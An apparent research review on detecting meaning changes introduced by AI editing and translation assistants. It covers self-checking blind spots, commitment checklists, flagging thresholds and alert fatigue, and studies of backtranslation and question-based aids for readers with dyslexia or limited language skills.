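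The study's biggest gap for a practical assistant is that it did not test how often the checklist rejects valid paraphrases. A judge that rejected every rewrite would have scored perfectly in the last column. The only harmless versions tested differed from the original just in their heading. GLM accepted 69 of 77 of these with the checklist and 74 of 78 without it. Other automatic checks are known to raise false alarms. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) made harmless edits to summaries and found that some of six common measures reacted strongly to changes in wording alone.

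### Why a model may miss its own changes

The cheapest judge is the assistant itself, but if it treats "might" and "will" as nearly the same when it edits, it will probably do so when it checks, and approve a change from one to the other.

Most of the evidence comes from tasks other than editing. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six models answer questions about medical images and then check their answers in a fresh session. The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers on average. The researchers also gave each model wrong answers from all six, without naming the source. Every model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own, after allowing for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. Having the model solve the problem again without seeing its first answer did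 not help much, because it repeated the same or a compatible error 79.0% of the time.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared checkers on nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. It measured how much more often an answer was right if the checker had accepted it. Self-checking gave the smallest improvement, and a checker from a different model family gave the largest. Models that solved the problems better were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

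A model may miss a change of meaning partly because it wrote the edit itself. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from outside. Adding the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3% on average. An assistant might therefore do better if it checks its edit in a new session, as though someone else had written it. However, *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that over several rounds of checking, models caught more wrong answers but became worse at recognising right ones.

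The experiment closest to document editing gives weaker support for a separate checker. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 Korean texts and programs that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The scoring may also have understated Claude's performance, because it matched keywords against Korean descriptions of the errors, and 20 of 30 Claude reviews in the runs behind the main comparison were in English. A single review by another model was not significantly better than a single review by Claude, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, brought no advantage.

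Using a different company's model doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. If two checkers each missed 8% of changed meanings, both would miss 0.64% if their errors were independent, but about 4.9% if their errors overlapped that much.

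Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much evidence as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. Ten judges with *ρ* = 0.206 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and the three leading models, with *ρ* = 0.56, are equivalent to about 1.4.

### Checking the commitments one by one

These results favour a check that asks specific questions over one that asks for a general verdict. When Jin and colleagues reduced an accepted answer to one visible detail and had the model look for that detail alone, the check withdrew 23.9% of the wrong answers and 12.1% of the right ones. An assistant could do something similar with an edit:

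1. List the commitments in the original before looking at the edit, including who will do what, when, how much, how often, how certainly and on what condition.
2. Find the words in the edit that express each commitment, and mark it as kept, changed or missing.
3. List the commitments in the edit and look for each in the original, to find additions.
4. Restore the original wording wherever a mismatch is not part of what the user asked for. If that is impossible without undoing the request, report the mismatch to the user.
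5. Run the check again on the repaired text.

The list starts from the original because an omission leaves nothing in the edit to look at. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that both people and models had more trouble spotting missing steps in an argument than contradictions or inventions. A different model, or at least a new session, should do the checking. For the tenant's letter, the first two steps and the repair would look like this:

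| Commitment in the original | In the edit | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Moving out is only possible | Changed: it is certain | Restore "might" |
| The move depends on the damp not being fixed | Changed: the damp is already the reason | Restore "if" and the present tense |
| The move would be in March | Kept | None |

The result is "I might move out in March if the damp isn't fixed", which is what the tenant wanted.

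None of these studies tested the whole procedure. Kaliutau's judge gets a checklist of kinds of commitment but does not have to list the commitments in a particular text, and a model that did list them could miss one. The procedure also works only if the assistant can tell what the original means. If the tenant types "I can now pay the new rent" but means "not", the software would list an ability to pay as a commitment and preserve it. Only the tenant knows which word they meant, so if other parts of the letter make "now" seem doubtful, the assistant should ask.

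## Deciding which changes to point out, and how

After an assistant has restored the commitments it can, some doubtful changes will remain because they may be part of what the user asked for. Suppose the tenant asks for a firmer letter and the assistant changes "I might move out" to "I will move out". This may be what the tenant wanted, or a threat they never meant to make. The assistant has to decide whether to mention the change.

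If the assistant says nothing, the tenant will probably send the letter without noticing the change. But if it lists everything it did, the list for a firmer version of a one-page letter could easily run to forty changes. Someone who reads slowly would find that list harder to read than the letter. Many people would skip it and still send the letter without noticing the decision to leave.

### When one change is worth mentioning

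A flag takes up the user's attention, and it pays off only if the user then settles something they would otherwise have got wrong. As an illustration, an assistant could flag a change if

*p* × *L* × (*r* − *d*) > *c*

where

- *p* is the chance that the change altered the meaning,
- *L* is the loss if it did and nobody puts it right,
- *r* is the chance that the user settles the matter correctly after seeing the flag,
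- *d* is the chance that the user would have noticed the change alone, and
- *c* is the cost of the user's attention, in the same units as *L*.

The expected loss is *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*) without a flag, and *p* × *L* × (1 − *r*) + *c* with one. Under the rule, the assistant should flag the change when the second total is smaller. The table uses invented numbers, with *p* = 0.05 and *L* = 200. If *L* is in minutes, the mistake would take the user more than three hours to sort out.

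| Reader and flag | *d* | *r* | *c* | *p* × *L* × (*r* − *d*) | Worth flagging? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely notices changes, clear flag | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2 | 7 | Yes |
| Usually notices changes, clear flag | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2 | 1 | No |
| Rarely notices changes, confusing flag | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2 | 2 | No gain |
| Rarely notices changes, long flag | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 | 7 | No |

If its flags are clear and short, an assistant should tell the reader who rarely notices changes about any change that is more than 1.4% likely to have altered the meaning. For the reader who usually notices, the threshold is 10%. But difficulty with reading also tends to raise *c* and lower *r*, so a badly written flag can cancel the whole benefit for the people who most need flags.

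Medicine labels show how easily a warning can fail in this way. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions*, a systematic review, describes a study by Webb and others in which 85 adults interpreted common warning labels. Most of the messages were confusing, and their language was too difficult. Suggested improvements included replacing "external" with "on your skin", and "prolonged or excessive exposure" with "limit your time in the sun". *Prescription Drug Labeling Medication Errors* cites research in which 53% of patients, especially those with limited literacy, had trouble with the text and icons on such labels. A flag such as "modality strengthened in sentence 3" would probably be just as confusing.

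### Forty changes at once

If 2 of an assistant's 40 changes altered the meaning and it had no idea which, it would have to use 0.05 as the value of *p* for every change. If it then applied the rule to each change separately, it would flag all 40 to the reader who rarely notices changes. Each flag looks worth the two minutes it takes, but together they take 80 minutes.

A detector can shorten the list. Suppose it flags 90% of the changes that alter the meaning and 10% of the harmless ones. If 2 changes alter the meaning and 38 are harmless, it will flag an average of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 changes that alter the meaning and 0.1 × 38 = 3.8 harmless ones. Only about a third of the flags will be right, even though the detector classifies 90% of the changes correctly.

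| What the assistant flags | Number of flags | Loss avoided (minutes) | Attention used (minutes) | Net gain (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 40 changes | 40 | 280 | 80 | 200 |
| The detector's choices | 5.6 | 252 | 11 | 241 |

The detector's flags are still worth reading, because a flagged change has a 32% chance of having altered the meaning, compared with 0.6% for an unflagged one. But this assumes that the user takes the sixth flag as seriously as the first, even after several false alarms.

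Evidence from hospitals and clinics suggests that people often don't. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed how 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York responded to about 1.3 million computer reminders, such as a note that a vaccine was due. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. If *r* fell at the same rate, it would drop from 0.8 for a single flag to 0.13 for six, hardly better than the reader's 0.1 chance of noticing unaided.

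The study's findings about clinics may not apply to letters, and it compared clinicians without assigning them different numbers of reminders. It also could not tell which reminders clinicians should have accepted, so some of the refusals were probably right. Clinicians did not gradually lose interest in six newly introduced reminders, but repetition seemed to matter as well. When the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient rose by five percentage points, acceptance fell by 10%. An assistant that has changed "might" to "will" in three places should therefore probably ask about it once.

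Psychologists call people's tendency to respond less after false alarms the *cry wolf* effect. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, frequent false alarms can lower trust, slow people's reactions and make them less likely to respond at all. The effect does not always occur. Drivers in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* ignored both reliable and unreliable warning sounds, and the paper cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false-alarm rates.

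Flags can also make people less careful about everything without a flag. Suppose the reader who usually notices changes stops checking and relies on the detector. Without it, this reader would have missed 0.6 of the two changes of meaning. With it, they miss the 0.2 that it fails to flag and wrongly settle a fifth of the 1.8 that it flags. That totals 0.56, so they have spent 11 minutes on flags for almost no benefit. For the reader who rarely notices changes, relying on the detector still cuts the total from 1.8 to 0.56.

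### Why weaker readers do not always need more flags

The rule seems to imply that people who notice fewer errors should get more flags. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) tested a similar idea in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*. They had 47 people, mostly students, correct the spelling in four passages of about 650 words. A simulated spell checker highlighted suspect words in red but offered no corrections. Its sensitive setting caught every misspelling but highlighted more correct words than its selective setting, which missed some errors, including most sound-alikes such as "there" for "their". The checker made the same total number of mistakes on both settings.

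On easy passages, the better editors left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while the weaker editors did better with the selective one. On difficult passages, the weaker editors did better with the sensitive setting, and the better editors did about equally well with both.

Perhaps a red highlight helps only people who know how to spell the word. Weaker editors had a lower *d*, but they may also have had a lower *r*, and a false alarm could lead them to change a word that was already right. The evidence that the best setting depends on ability is mixed. Only one of eight tests of ability alone was significant, but three of four tests that also took the difficulty of the passage into account were.

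Letting users choose how many flags they see may not solve the problem. Of the 35 participants who had a preference between settings, no significant majority chose the one that had helped them more. Gadala and colleagues recommend setting the threshold by testing each tool with its intended users on realistic tasks.

Twenty-one participants had a first language other than English, but the analysis grouped people by ability, so it does not show whether second-language writers need a different setting. Only one participant described their spelling as poor.

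Some direct evidence suggests that flags help people with dyslexia find spelling mistakes. A11y Paradise's *A Spellchecker for Dyslexia* describes Real Check, a program for Spanish that looks for real words used by mistake, such as "saca" (take out) for "casa" (house). It swaps each word for similar ones and checks whether any of the resulting phrases is more common in a collection of over 8 million books. In an experiment with 34 people, 17 of them with dyslexia, the dyslexic participants corrected sentences faster and more accurately with the program's output. But the experiment tested flags on mistakes already in the text, and a change to a commitment is harder to judge because both versions are good Spanish or English.

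### Marking changes and warning about them

Tracked changes show deleted words struck through and new words beside them, so the user doesn't have to search for the differences. In *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) surveyed 64 professionals in the United States, and 17% said they copied a model's new version of a document in full.

The same paper tested InkSync, an editor built on GPT-4, then a leading model. InkSync proposes a list of separate edits rather than a new draft. Each edit shows the original words and their replacement, and the original stays in place until the user accepts the edit. People rated these suggestions easier to work into an email than suggestions in a separate chat window (4.3 against 3.2 out of 5), and they edited faster. But they did not leave significantly fewer mistakes and informal phrases in the email.

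The model also labels any edit that adds information to the document, and InkSync shows a warning beside the edit. The user can press a button to get suggested web searches for checking the new claim. The labels matched a person's judgement on 97.5% of 200 edits.

To test the warnings, the researchers had 35 people adapt travel agency emails for trips to Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia. They secretly told the model to introduce subtle factual errors in about half of its replies. Participants kept 23.4% of the inaccurate edits out of the email without warnings, and 43.5% with the warnings and suggested searches. When a participant later audited the finished email in a view that highlighted everything the model had written, the share of errors prevented or detected reached 73%.

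That is a large improvement, though more than half of the errors still got through at the editing stage. Participants started only about two checks per session on average, and each took 44 seconds. The measure counts only inaccurate edits, so someone who rejected every suggestion would have scored 100%. The task without warnings seems to have always come first, so practice may explain some of the gain.

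A slow reader would get much less from this design. The participants were professionals, many of whom edited documents several times a day. They could check a claim about Madagascar online, but a reader could not look up what the tenant meant. The warning also applies only to added information, so an edit that drops "unless you have asked us for more time" might not trigger it. Tracked changes would show that deletion, but no more prominently than a deleted comma. Highlighting possible errors has had poor results in translation too.

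### Making people stop and think

A different approach is to make users think before they can continue. A *cognitive forcing function* is a step in the interface that interrupts quick acceptance, for example by asking why the AI's answer might be wrong. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that such steps reduced over-reliance in earlier research on AI-assisted decisions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), who tested the idea on writing, report that the steps that worked best also tended to annoy people.

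They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up the minutes of a meeting. For each task, an AI had produced a plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered a forcing question if their group had one, then rated the work again and wrote feedback. There were four groups:

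- *Assumptions*: participants chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed.
- *What if*: they chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- *Both*: they answered both questions.
- *None*: they simply pressed a button to proceed.

Participants who answered the assumptions question accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who answered the what-if question accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was significant (p = 0.008), but neither group differed significantly from participants who were asked no question. The experiment therefore suggests that the assumptions question works better than the what-if question, but gives little reason to think that it works better than asking no question.

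As published, a second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, conflicts with this result. It found that the assumptions question lowered the odds of accurate feedback to 0.45 times those of the group with no question. It also ranked the four groups in exactly the opposite order from the simple averages and reversed the difference between tasks with and without errors. The two analyses may have coded right and wrong answers in opposite ways, in which case the assumptions question would have helped.

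In separate interviews with 12 people, the questions did prompt some participants to go back to source documents they had barely looked at. This is useful for people who can read the source but haven't bothered to. The tenant would have to do more slow reading. Some of the source documents in the experiment were more than 900 words long, and the participants' reported backgrounds do not include dyslexia or reading difficulty.

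### Asking what the user meant

Both forcing questions are about the AI's plan, which the user has to study before answering. An assistant can instead ask about the user's own intention. The table compares this with other ways of handling the change from "might" to "will".

| Form | What the tenant gets | What the tenant has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked changes | "Might" struck out and "will" added, among all the other edits | Find the change and judge the wording |
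| Written summary | "Your letter now says you have decided to leave." | Read it and notice if it is wrong |
| Spoken notice | The same sentence read aloud | Listen and notice if it is wrong |
| Undoing the change | A letter that still says "might" | Nothing |
| Question about intent | "Do you mean you might leave, or that you will?" | Say which |

Undoing the change is best when the user asked only for spelling corrections, because it takes none of the user's attention and does not depend on *r*. But if the tenant asked for a firmer letter, undoing the change could remove what they asked for.

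A summary is useful if it states what the text now commits the user to. Telling the tenant "I made the letter more direct" would be accurate but would not alert them to anything. Four second-language writers interviewed by Kim and colleagues wanted explanations of how each paraphrase differed from their own sentence, for example, that one option was more polite than another. A standing notice that AI can make mistakes is even less informative than a vague summary, because it applies equally to every change. Goodman and colleagues found that telling people with dyslexia that their email tool contained AI made no significant difference to how they saw the tool or their writing.

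Speech can make any of these messages easier to take in, and guidance from the University of Florida (2021) describes text-to-speech as useful for students with dyslexia who understand spoken language well. But listeners can't skim, so reading forty changes aloud would be even worse than printing them. Spoken notices suit someone with limited English only if the assistant speaks their first language, and playing them in public may be awkward if the letter is about something private, such as unpaid rent.

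The tenant also already knows the answer to the question about intent. "Do you mean you might leave, or that you will?" is about a decision that only the tenant can make. If the assistant instead asked "Is 'will' correct here?", the tenant would have to judge the English, and might well say yes because the sentence is grammatical. The question about intent should therefore have a higher *r* than a flag about wording. The assistant can then write the answer into the letter, so the tenant doesn't have to edit anything. Offering both meanings is probably safer than asking "Is this all right?", because a person who trusts the assistant's English may simply say yes.

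Such a question might have helped one student in the study by Kim and colleagues. The student wrote in an email, "I just realized that I did not apply for the dorm," and accepted a paraphrase saying that they had missed the deadline. They later polished the sentence again, correcting "dormi" to "dormitory", but kept the new claim about the deadline. The change was harmless if the deadline had passed, but otherwise the university might have turned down a student who could still have applied. Asking "Has the deadline passed?" would have settled the matter without testing the student's English.

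The same study shows why an assistant has to choose its questions carefully. Eight participants used paraphrasing to compose sentences, and one of them typed rough keywords for the tool to turn into English. In that case nearly every word changes at the user's request, so asking about each change would be absurd. The assistant also has to ask at the right time. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's record for another reason. The assistant should ask whether the tenant is leaving just before it hands over the letter, when the answer can still change it.

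The case for asking about intent is based more on reasoning than on tests. The experiments on InkSync and on forcing questions did not test this approach, and neither specifically recruited people with dyslexia or limited English. Kim and colleagues studied second-language writers but did not measure whether the aids helped them catch a changed meaning. The question could also fail if the tenant has not decided whether to leave, or answers quickly just to get the letter finished.

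Asking the user what a text means doesn't help when somebody else wrote it. If the assistant cannot tell whether "may" in a landlord's notice gives permission or describes a possibility, the tenant could only guess. The assistant would do better to keep the landlord's sentence beside the simpler one, say in plain words what is unclear, and offer to write a short message asking the landlord what it means.

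## Checking a translation the user cannot read

An assistant can settle what a tenant's English letter should say by asking, "Do you mean you might leave, or that you will?" But if the assistant then translates the letter for a landlord who reads only Spanish, the tenant cannot tell whether the translation means the same thing. Reading it slowly, hearing it aloud or seeing the changed words marked would not help, because the tenant knows no Spanish.

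### Four aids

In the kidney medicine instruction that Deng and colleagues describe, the Chinese turned "hold" into "keep taking". Before handing it over, a nurse who reads English but no Chinese could use four kinds of aid:

1. *A quality score or error highlights.* A program trained on people's ratings of translations compares the Chinese with the English and predicts how good the translation is. It shows a score or a label, or colours the Chinese words it suspects. The nurse learns that there may be a mistake, but not what it is.
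2. *A written assessment.* A language model reads both texts and describes the quality of the translation in a few English sentences. It might report that the Chinese tells the patient to carry on with the medicine, but the nurse has to take its word for this.
3. *A backtranslation.* The nurse compares it with the English original, and the words "keep taking" should give the mistake away.
4. *A question table.* AskQE, the question-based check that Ki and colleagues built, writes questions about the English original and answers each one twice, from the original and from the backtranslation. Asked what the patient should do with the medicine, it would show "hold it" beside "keep taking it".

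Scores, highlights and written assessments give the nurse a judgment of the translation, while backtranslations and question tables give the nurse two things to compare so they can judge it themselves.

### How a backtranslation can hide an error or invent one

A backtranslation is a round trip, like the ones Laban and colleagues used to measure damage to documents. The translation back can undo a mistake made in the first translation, or add a new one. Here is an invented example of each.

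| English original | Spanish translation | What the Spanish means | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the kidney medicine until you speak to the doctor. | Mantenga la medicina para los riñones hasta que hable con el médico. | Keep up the kidney medicine until you speak to the doctor. | Hold the kidney medicine until you speak to the doctor. |
| There is damp in the bedroom. | Hay humedad en el dormitorio. | There is damp in the bedroom. | There is humidity in the bedroom. |

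In English, "hold" can mean either to pause something or to keep it as it is. The Spanish translation has the wrong meaning, but translating it back into English may produce "hold" again, so the two English sentences would match. In the second example, the Spanish is right. "Humedad" can mean either damp or humidity, and the translation back into English has the wrong one, so the tenant might waste time rewording a good sentence.

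*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) warns of both problems. Ki and colleagues are more optimistic. They expect that a good translation system will rarely mask an error when translating back, and at worst will add errors that make the check too cautious. This seems reasonable for most errors, but less so when the original is ambiguous. A question table would not catch the "hold" error either, because its second set of answers comes from the same backtranslation, so both sets would contain "hold it".

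The sender can prevent this error by writing "stop taking" instead of "hold" before translating. The clinicians Deng and colleagues interviewed often used simpler words for similar reasons when speaking to patients through an interpreter.

### An experiment with all four aids

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested the aids on 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish. They excluded one person who failed both attention checks, leaving 72 people, 18 for each aid.

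Participants imagined wanting to pass on official COVID-19 advice to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. For each of 20 English sentences with Spanish translations, they decided whether the translation was safe to share or needed review by a bilingual person, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Then they saw the aid for the same sentence and answered again.

Ten of the translations were safe to share, including five with harmless slips such as a misspelling. The other ten were unsafe, mostly because they contained a planted error that changed, dropped or added something important. Five bilingual people had judged 40 candidates, and the researchers kept the 20 on which the five agreed most.

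| Aid | Right decisions without the aid | Right decisions with it | Switched from right to wrong | Safe translations approved with the aid | Unsafe translations approved with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 7.8% | 84.8% | 31.3% |
| Backtranslation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 7.2% | 80.5% | 37.8% |
| Written assessment | 63.4% | 69.3% | 13.3% | 70.9% | 31.9% |
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 10.0% | 75.3% | 45.4% |

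Ki and colleagues use "over-reliance" to mean switching from a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the aid. The last column shows over-reliance in the usual sense.

People using the question table made significantly more correct decisions than those using highlights or a written assessment. Their lead over the backtranslation group was not significant, and they had already done best without any aid. Backtranslation improved decisions by 11.3 percentage points and the question table by 10.6, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

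Part of every gain may come from looking at the sentence a second time. People shown highlights also had a second look and improved by only 5.4 points, which was not significant, so a second look probably explains less than half of the gain from backtranslation.

The highlights appeared on the Spanish words, which participants couldn't read. One complained that knowing a word was wrong was useless without knowing what it meant. Participants also rated highlights the most tiring and least helpful aid.

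People who had a written assessment caught almost as many unsafe translations as people with the question table, but they rejected many more safe ones. They approved 70.9% of the safe translations, slightly below the 73.3% approval rate across all participants when they had no aid. One person wrote that the assessment "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." A reader who cannot check the answers has little reason to resist a wrong one, which may be why written assessments caused the most switches from right to wrong decisions, even though people rated them as helpful as the question table.

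Bad translations remained harder to judge than good ones. Without an aid, participants approved 49.1% of the unsafe translations, no better than chance. Even with the question table, they approved nearly a third.

### What the results would mean in ordinary use

Half of the translations in the experiment were unsafe, far more than usual. Mehandru and colleagues cite an earlier test of Google Translate on hospital discharge instructions, in which 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones had errors that could cause significant harm.

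Suppose people used the question table on 1,000 sentences, of which 20 were unsafe, and judged them as well as in the experiment. They would hold back 14 of the unsafe sentences and share 6. They would also hold back 149 safe ones, so more than nine in ten of the sentences they sent for review would be safe. Without an aid, they would hold back fewer unsafe sentences (10) and more safe ones (262). The table helps, but it still leaves the bilingual reviewer a lot of work, and people may well become less careful when nearly everything they check turns out to be right.

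AskQE scored 75.75% in simulated decisions, but enough of the translations were good that approving all of them would probably have scored nearly as well. Ki and colleagues also tried a rule that tolerated up to five mismatched answers per text. AskQE asked only about 3.4 questions per text, so this rule can seldom have rejected anything, yet it was right 74.19% of the time. The simulated score is therefore weak evidence that AskQE catches bad translations. The experiment with people is better evidence, because approving everything there would have scored only 50%.

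However, the planted errors may have made the task easier. A language model had added them to professional translations, so they didn't come from a system that misinterpreted the English. This made errors like "hold", which translating back into English can undo, less likely. English and Spanish also share many similar words, which may have helped participants guess.

Everyone in the experiment said they could read long and difficult English texts without help. A tenant with dyslexia would find it much harder to compare a letter with its backtranslation, and a question table might suit them better. In the experiment, the table had two or three questions per sentence, each about ten words long. An assistant could read out only the questions whose answers differed, though nobody has tested this approach.

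### Scoring decisions by confidence

A person who wrongly approves a translation but has doubts may still ask someone else to look at it, while a person who feels certain will just send it. *Confidence-weighted accuracy* tries to take account of this difference. For *n* decisions, it is

(1/*n*) × Σ *s* × *c*/5

where *s* is 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, and *c* is the person's confidence from 1 to 5. The score runs from −1, for someone who is always wrong and always certain, to 1, for someone who is always right and always certain.

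Suppose the tenant judges three translations, getting one right with confidence 5, one right with confidence 2 and one wrong with confidence 4. The score is (1 + 0.4 − 0.8)/3 = 0.2. If their confidence in the wrong judgment were 1, the score would be (1 + 0.4 − 0.2)/3 = 0.4.

In the experiment by Ki and colleagues, participants scored 0.488 with the question table, 0.388 with backtranslation, 0.353 with written assessments and 0.239 with highlights. All four groups had scored between 0.156 and 0.282 without an aid. On unsafe translations alone, the average without an aid was 0.024, which means confident mistakes almost cancelled out confident right answers.

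Ki and colleagues take a high score as a sign of well-calibrated confidence, but the formula does not really measure calibration. Someone who is right 60% of the time scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 if they always report a confidence of 5, but only 0.12 if they always report 3. Anyone who is right more than half the time can raise their score by reporting higher confidence. An aid that only made people more confident could therefore appear to improve their reliance, which is a good reason to look at accuracy as well.

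### Physicians and dangerous errors

Mehandru and colleagues tested two of the aids on 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The test used 28 sentences from real discharge instructions, which Google Translate had translated into Chinese. Three bilingual physicians had judged whether each translation was accurate and how much harm it could do. The researchers had chosen sentences likely to be mistranslated, and the bilingual physicians rated 13 of the 28 translations as inaccurate.

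The physicians first decided without help whether to give each translation to a patient. Then 35 saw a backtranslation. The other 30 saw a label, based on an automatic quality score, that described the translation as consistent with the original, keeping most of its meaning, or keeping only some of it.

The labels raised confidence-weighted accuracy from 11.2% to 19.6%. Backtranslation made no significant difference (7.9% and 8.6%). But backtranslation was much better on sentences that could harm a patient. The table shows how many physicians in each group made the right decision on five of the sentences.

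| Subject of the sentence | Possible harm from the translation | With backtranslation | With quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons draining a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Painkillers to avoid | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The labels explain much of this. Of the nine translations that carried a moderate risk or worse, the software described two as consistent with the original and five as keeping most of its meaning. A translation can keep most of the meaning of a sentence about antibiotics and still get the dose wrong. A physician who sees the wrong dose in a backtranslation knows at once that it matters, but a general quality score doesn't measure how serious an error is.

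Backtranslation also had a drawback. Physicians who saw a backtranslation scored better on inaccurate translations than those who saw a label, but worse on accurate ones, probably in part because translating the Chinese back made some good translations look bad. This tradeoff may be acceptable for discharge instructions, since using an interpreter's time unnecessarily is less serious than giving a patient a bad translation that could be fatal.

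Physicians who had seen backtranslations were also less confident about using the system at work (1.6 out of 5) than those who had seen labels (2.6). Their lower confidence may have been more sensible, given how many of the translations were wrong.

### Why backtranslation can raise confidence and not quality

An earlier experiment seems to contradict these results. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, asked 52 English speakers to use a translation system to write web-form requests in Czech or Estonian, such as a special request to a hotel. Users typed each request in English, saw the translation and reworded the English until they were satisfied. For each request, the software showed a different combination of backtranslation, highlights on doubtful words and suggested paraphrases, or no aid. Native speakers of Czech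 and Estonian then rated 2,486 finished translations.

When a backtranslation was available, users' confidence was about 0.6 points higher on a five-point scale, but translation quality was less than 0.1 points higher, not a significant difference. Confidence also correlated only weakly with quality (0.14).

The results probably differ mainly because the tasks were different. Ki and Mehandru asked people to recognise a bad translation, while Zouhar asked them to produce a better one. A backtranslation can show users that something has gone wrong, but not how to fix it. Since they can't read the translation, they have to guess which English words caused the problem.

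Users had to guess how to reword the English, and some guesses worked. The system had translated "English" in "I teach my son English" as the Czech word for an Englishman, and one user fixed this by changing "English" to "English language". But when another user changed "has expired" to "out of date" in a sentence about an ID card, the Czech described the card as obsolete.

Rewording also moved some messages away from what the user was supposed to ask. When backtranslation was the only aid, rewording improved the match between the translation and the user's English by 0.33 points. But the user's English moved 0.24 points away from the request on the form, so the translation ended up only 0.10 points closer to that request, a gain that was not significant. Zouhar and colleagues note that raters may have marked down harmless rewordings. Still, a user who keeps rewording until the backtranslation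 looks right can end up with a good translation of the wrong message. An assistant that rewords a text to make it easier to translate should therefore check that the new English still means the same as the old.

The studies also differed in their share of bad translations. Raters gave the translations in Zouhar's experiment an average of 4.19 out of 5 for overall quality, so most backtranslations would have looked fine and reassured the user. Nearly half of the translations in Mehandru's study were inaccurate, and their backtranslations often gave physicians good reason for doubt. Backtranslation may well raise or lower confidence depending on what it shows, but the low correlation in Zouhar's experiment suggests that users are often reassured when they shouldn't be.

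### When the user is the recipient

In all three experiments, the participants could read the original. They were in the position of the sender, like the nurse or the tenant writing to a Spanish-speaking landlord. But many people use an assistant to translate something they have received, such as a letter from a hospital or a notice from a landlord. These recipients can read the translation but not the original, so they have different aids to choose from. Ki and colleagues discuss how each aid would have to change:

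| Aid | For a sender | For a recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | Mark words the sender cannot read | Mark words the recipient can read |
| Written assessment | In the sender's language | In the recipient's language |
| Backtranslation | Can be compared with the original | No use, because it is in the language the recipient cannot read |
| Question table | Compares the original with the backtranslation | Needs another machine-made version of the original in the recipient's language |

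Highlights were the least useful aid for senders but might help recipients more. A patient who sees "keep taking" highlighted at least knows what to ask the hospital about. A written assessment could explain the doubt, although words for confidence may not be equally strong in every language. A question table would compare answers from two machine versions of the original, and if both got "hold" wrong, the answers would agree despite the error. Ki and colleagues leave testing recipient versions of these aids to future work.

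Deng and colleagues describe earlier laboratory studies that gave recipients extra help, such as two translations of the same message or highlighted key words. Recipients felt they understood more, but the studies did not establish whether they understood what the sender meant.

If the sender is present, they can check the translation with the reader. Many of the clinicians in Deng's interviews used *teach-back*, in which patients explain in their own words what they are going to do. A patient who answers "I'll keep taking the kidney medicine" reveals the error, even though nobody in the room can read both languages. A patient asked only whether they understood would probably say yes. If the answer also has to be machine-translated, that could add mistakes, but teach-back still tests what the patient will do rather than how well two sentences match. Someone reading a translated letter at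 home can similarly send the hospital a short message saying what they plan to do and asking whether it is right.

### The US rule on human review

American law requires a qualified person to check translations of important health texts. The National Health Law Program's *Title VI and Section 1557 Language Access Requirements* (2025) explains that the rule covers organisations that receive federal money for health programmes, the US Department of Health and Human Services, and the insurance marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act.

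Under 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3) (eCFR, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*), a qualified human translator must review a machine translation when the text is "critical to the rights, benefits, or meaningful access" of a person with limited English, when "accuracy is essential", or when the original contains "complex, non-literal or technical language". Discharge instructions would normally meet at least one of these conditions, and the kidney instruction clearly does.

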